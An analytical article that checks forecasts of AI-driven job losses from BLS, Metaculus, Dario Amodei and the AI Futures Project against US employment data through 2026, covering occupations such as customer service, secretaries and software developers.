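In November 2024 BLS economists named 18 occupations as examples of those they expected AI to affect. They include customer service representatives, paralegals, graphic designers, technical writers, translators, models, several kinds of sales representative and four kinds of secretary. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* lists all 18.

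The first results came on 15 May 2026, when BLS published its employer survey for May 2025. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in the 18 occupations, which have about 10 million workers, fell by 0.2 per cent in a year, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry, employment in the group fell by 1.6 per cent for the second year in a row.

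The largest losses were in these occupations, as the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports:

| Occupation | Change in jobs, May 2024 to May 2025 | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −130,180 | −4.8% |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | −31,030 | −1.8% |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, non-technical products | −28,670 | −2.3% |

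Employment in the 17 occupations other than medical secretaries fell by 1.6 per cent, or roughly 146,000 jobs, and customer service accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that loss. The other 16 together lost only about 0.3 per cent. Excluding medical secretaries makes the group's decline steeper, but if customer service is excluded instead, the remaining 17 occupations grew by about 1.5 per cent, nearly twice the rate for all jobs. These calculations are rough because the published size of the group is rounded.

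Employment growth in a flagged occupation does not by itself contradict BLS, so a fair test compares each occupation with its own projection. Gizmodo writes that BLS got medical secretaries wrong, but BLS said only that AI would make them more productive. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (Rieley and Colato, 2026) projects 4.2 per cent growth for them because demand for healthcare is strong. It also projects growth for graphic designers, translators and most of the flagged sales jobs.

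By that test, BLS has the direction right for customer service and general secretaries but may have it wrong for sales engineers. It projects that employment of sales engineers will rise by 5.5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, but their employment fell by 13.2 per cent between May 2022, the last survey before ChatGPT, and May 2025. Employment of credit authorisers and clerks fell by 26.2 per cent in the same three years, compared with a projected fall of 6.2 per cent for the decade to 2034. That occupation has only about 12,000 people, so its survey figure is less reliable than the one for customer service.

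None of these figures shows that AI is the cause. Companies also move customer service abroad and let customers solve problems on websites, and both trends began before ChatGPT.

### One year's loss against ten years' projection

BLS projected a loss of 153,700 customer service representative jobs between 2024 and 2034. The employer survey recorded a loss 85 per cent as large in a single year.

The two figures come from different series. The projections count all jobs, including self-employment, and start from 2.81 million customer service representatives in 2024. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed and implies about 2.71 million in May 2024. It also pools three years of answers, which blurs the change from one year to the next.

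However, the projections show a similar drop. The latest edition of BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists 2,666,000 customer service jobs in 2025, 148,000 fewer than the previous edition gave for 2024. The previous edition projected a fall to 2,660,300 by 2034, so employment nearly reached the ten-year projection in the first year. Part of the drop could be a revision, and the projections are not independent of the employer survey because they rely heavily on it.

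BLS responded by lowering the starting point of its projection, but it did not project a faster decline. It now expects a fall of 5.3 per cent by 2035, compared with 5.0 and 5.5 per cent in the two previous editions. That is about half a per cent a year, a tenth of the 4.8 per cent fall in the latest survey. If employment kept falling by 4.8 per cent a year, it would be 39 per cent lower after ten years. One year of data is too little to justify that extrapolation, but the next two surveys should show whether half a per cent a year is still plausible.

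### The projections for 2025 to 2035

In its latest projections, published on 27 August 2026, BLS expects total employment to grow by 3.5 per cent by 2035, from 170.3 to 176.2 million. Office and administrative support has the largest projected decline of the 22 broad groups, at 4.0 per cent or 752,100 jobs. BLS expects employment to fall by 1.4 per cent in sales and 0.4 per cent in production. It expects healthcare support to grow by 13.3 per cent. It also expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3 per cent, partly because companies need people to build and run AI systems.

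Which occupations go first depends on whether one counts jobs or percentages. Cashiers lose the most jobs (200,600), followed by general office clerks (156,200), customer service representatives (141,800) and general secretaries (114,100). The steepest percentage declines are in much smaller occupations:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | −34.4% |
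| Telephone operators | nearly −28% |
| Switchboard operators | −26% |
| Data entry keyers | −25.5% |
| Order clerks | −17.5% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | −15.9% |
| Bank tellers | −13.2% |

Few people in 1990 would have been surprised by this order, and much of it has little to do with language models. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that BLS attributes the decline in telephone and switchboard jobs to automated phone systems, and the decline in data entry jobs to several technologies, including software that reads printed text.

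The biggest change from the previous edition is for general secretaries, whose employment BLS now projects to fall by 6.0 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent a year ago. The projected loss for cashiers shrank from 9.9 to 6.5 per cent. Revisions this large after one year suggest that the order among declining occupations is uncertain.

### New classes of AI exposure

Alongside the projections, BLS published a classification of occupations by exposure to AI, described in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It combines five existing scores. Three estimate what AI could do: the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, the labels of Eloundou and colleagues, and a score by Eisfeldt and colleagues. Two measure actual use of AI: Anthropic's observed exposure and a Microsoft score from conversations with Copilot.

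BLS converts each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two use ranks. An algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs of medians into four classes: low, moderate, high and very high. The top class contains 206 occupations, according to TechInformed.

Combining scores should reduce the influence of any one score's errors, but these five are less independent than they appear. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues with an older AI model, and Anthropic scores a task as zero if Eloundou and colleagues labelled it unexposed. Three of the five therefore share the same idea of exposure. BLS also notes that the theoretical scores are based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier.

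BLS states that a class "is not a forecast of employment growth or decline". For example, it puts both customer service representatives and web developers in the top class, but projects that employment will fall by 5.3 per cent for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4 per cent for web developers. Because BLS fixed the classes in August 2026 for every occupation it projects, researchers could still check in a few years whether they improve on the projections, as Frey and Osborne's scores did in Atalay's test.

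### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, launched the *Labor Automation Tournament* in 2026, with 93 questions about work and $35,000 in prizes. Participants forecast the percentage change in employment from 2025 for 15 occupations or groups of occupations. The organisers also consulted an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They will use BLS's employer survey to decide the answers.

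The table gives some of the median forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on 5 December 2026. The last column gives the middle half of the combined forecast, so the forecasters see a 25% chance of a result below that range and a 25% chance of a result above it.

| Occupation | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −1.4% | −6.7% | −10.4% | −32% to +5% |
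| Financial specialists | −0.4% | −3.3% | −9.7% | −27% to +4% |
| Services sales representatives | −0.5% | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27% to +3% |
| Designers | −1.6% | −4.9% | −7.9% | −26% to +6% |
| Labourers and movers | – | −1.8% | −6.5% | −23% to +7% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | – | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19% to +8% |
| School teachers | – | −0.9% | −3.3% | −13% to +4% |
| Construction workers | – | +2.5% | −0.7% | −16% to +12% |
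| Registered nurses | +3.5% | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1% to +29% |
| All jobs | 0.0% | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11% to +5% |

The forecast order of displacement changes with the date. Designers rank first in 2027, slightly ahead of software developers, but fourth by 2035. The ranges for the first four occupations overlap almost completely, so the forecast separates office work from nursing but gives little information about the order within office work.

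The order broadly follows the exposure scores, with two exceptions that Metaculus explains by forecasters' judgments about adoption. Teachers have high exposure, but forecasters expect schools and parents to want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers have low exposure, but forecasters expect robots to take over some of their work by 2035.

Forecasters on Metaculus' Labor Automation Forecasting Hub have become less pessimistic since its launch in spring 2026. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported that the most exposed occupations were expected to shrink by 17.2 per cent by 2035. No occupation now has a median forecast that low. If AI's benchmark results stagnate, forecasters expect total employment to grow by 0.7 per cent by 2035. The difference from the main forecast for total employment suggests that they expect further progress in AI to reduce the number of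 jobs by about 3 per cent.

BLS and Metaculus disagree most clearly about software developers. BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects that their employment will grow by 15.8 per cent, or 267,700 jobs. At a steady rate, that would be about 3 per cent in two years and 8 per cent in five. Metaculus forecasters expect falls of 1.4 and 6.7 per cent over the same periods. BLS assumes that cheaper software will raise demand enough to employ more developers, as cheaper cloth once did for weavers, but most of the forecasters seem to doubt it.

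### Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. His forecast is about a level of seniority rather than an occupation. It is hard to refute because he said "could", but its numbers can be checked against the outcome in May 2030.

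The forecast order has held so far. In US payroll records, employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen mainly among workers aged 22 to 25, although the decline began before Amodei made his forecast.

The fall in employment is far smaller than Amodei described. Employment of these young workers fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, or about 3 per cent a year. Losing half of the jobs in five years would require a fall of about 13 per cent a year. The forecast has already failed on its shortest timeline, since the US unemployment rate was 4 per cent in November 2026, eighteen months after the interview.

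Metaculus forecasters expect part of what Amodei described. Their median forecast for unemployment among new graduates is 7.9 per cent in 2027, 9.5 per cent in 2030 and 10.5 per cent in 2035, up from about 6 per cent when the questions opened. These figures cover only graduates, so they imply much lower unemployment among all workers than Amodei's range. The forecasters also expect 48 per cent of new graduates to be underemployed in 2030 and 56 per cent in 2035. Underemployed usually means working in a job that doesn't require a degree. If entry-level office jobs disappear, many graduates may take other work, and much of the loss would not show up in the unemployment rate.

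### AI researchers and software engineers at AI companies

The AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI research to be among the first occupations to be automated. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. By contrast, the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected their own job to be among the last automated.

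The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been moving earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group considers this milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

That definition refers to layoffs, but an AI company could meet it and go on hiring engineers because each of them now gets more done. A bank would probably rather lose all its accountants than all its computers, and it still employs accountants. BLS expects something like this. It projects that employment of computer and information research scientists will grow 21.8 per cent by 2035, among the ten fastest rates of any occupation. Both forecasts could be right if AI becomes able to do the research but companies still want people to direct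 it. They conflict if AI can do the whole job, because extra demand for research would then create no work for people.

### The forecasts so far

| Forecaster | First occupations named | Deadline | Evidence to date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, November 2024 | Customer service and other flagged office and sales jobs | 2033 | Group down 0.2% in a year, all jobs up 0.8%; customer service down 4.8% | Supported for customer service, too early for the group |
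| BLS, August 2026 | Typists, telephone operators, data entry keyers | 2035 | No survey since publication | Too early |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Entry-level office workers | May 2030 | Young workers in exposed jobs down about 11% since late 2022; unemployment 4% | Order supported; one-year version contradicted; size by 2030 too early |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | Designers, then software developers | 2027, 2030, 2035 | No question on occupations decided yet | Too early |
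| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers | 2027, for capability | AI writes most code at leading laboratories | Too early |

The next two editions of the employer survey will test BLS's list of flagged occupations. The most useful test would compare employment in each flagged occupation with its projection and with employment in unflagged occupations that have similar pay and education. For customer service, companies would also have to report how many enquiries AI, foreign call centres and domestic staff each handle, because total employment does not show how the work is divided among them.

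The same survey will show whether BLS or Metaculus made the more accurate forecast for software developers. BLS published its May 2025 figures a year after collecting them, so the May 2027 figures should appear around May 2028. The two forecasts differ by about 4 percentage points for 2027, which may be too little to detect, and by about 14 points for 2030. Because the survey pools answers, a clear result will take longer.

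Testing Amodei's forecast will require payroll records by age, continued to May 2030, and a definition of entry-level that everyone accepts in advance. The easiest definition is people under 26 in exposed occupations, but it would miss older people who change careers.

Official statistics will be of little use for testing the AI Futures Project's forecast. BLS counted about 40,300 computer and information research scientists in 2024, but that category includes many people outside AI, and BLS classifies many engineers at AI companies as software developers. A better test would use the companies' own counts of researchers and engineers, and the share of their research that AI completes without human help. If the companies' research output rises while they hire fewer researchers, AI is probably displacing researchers.
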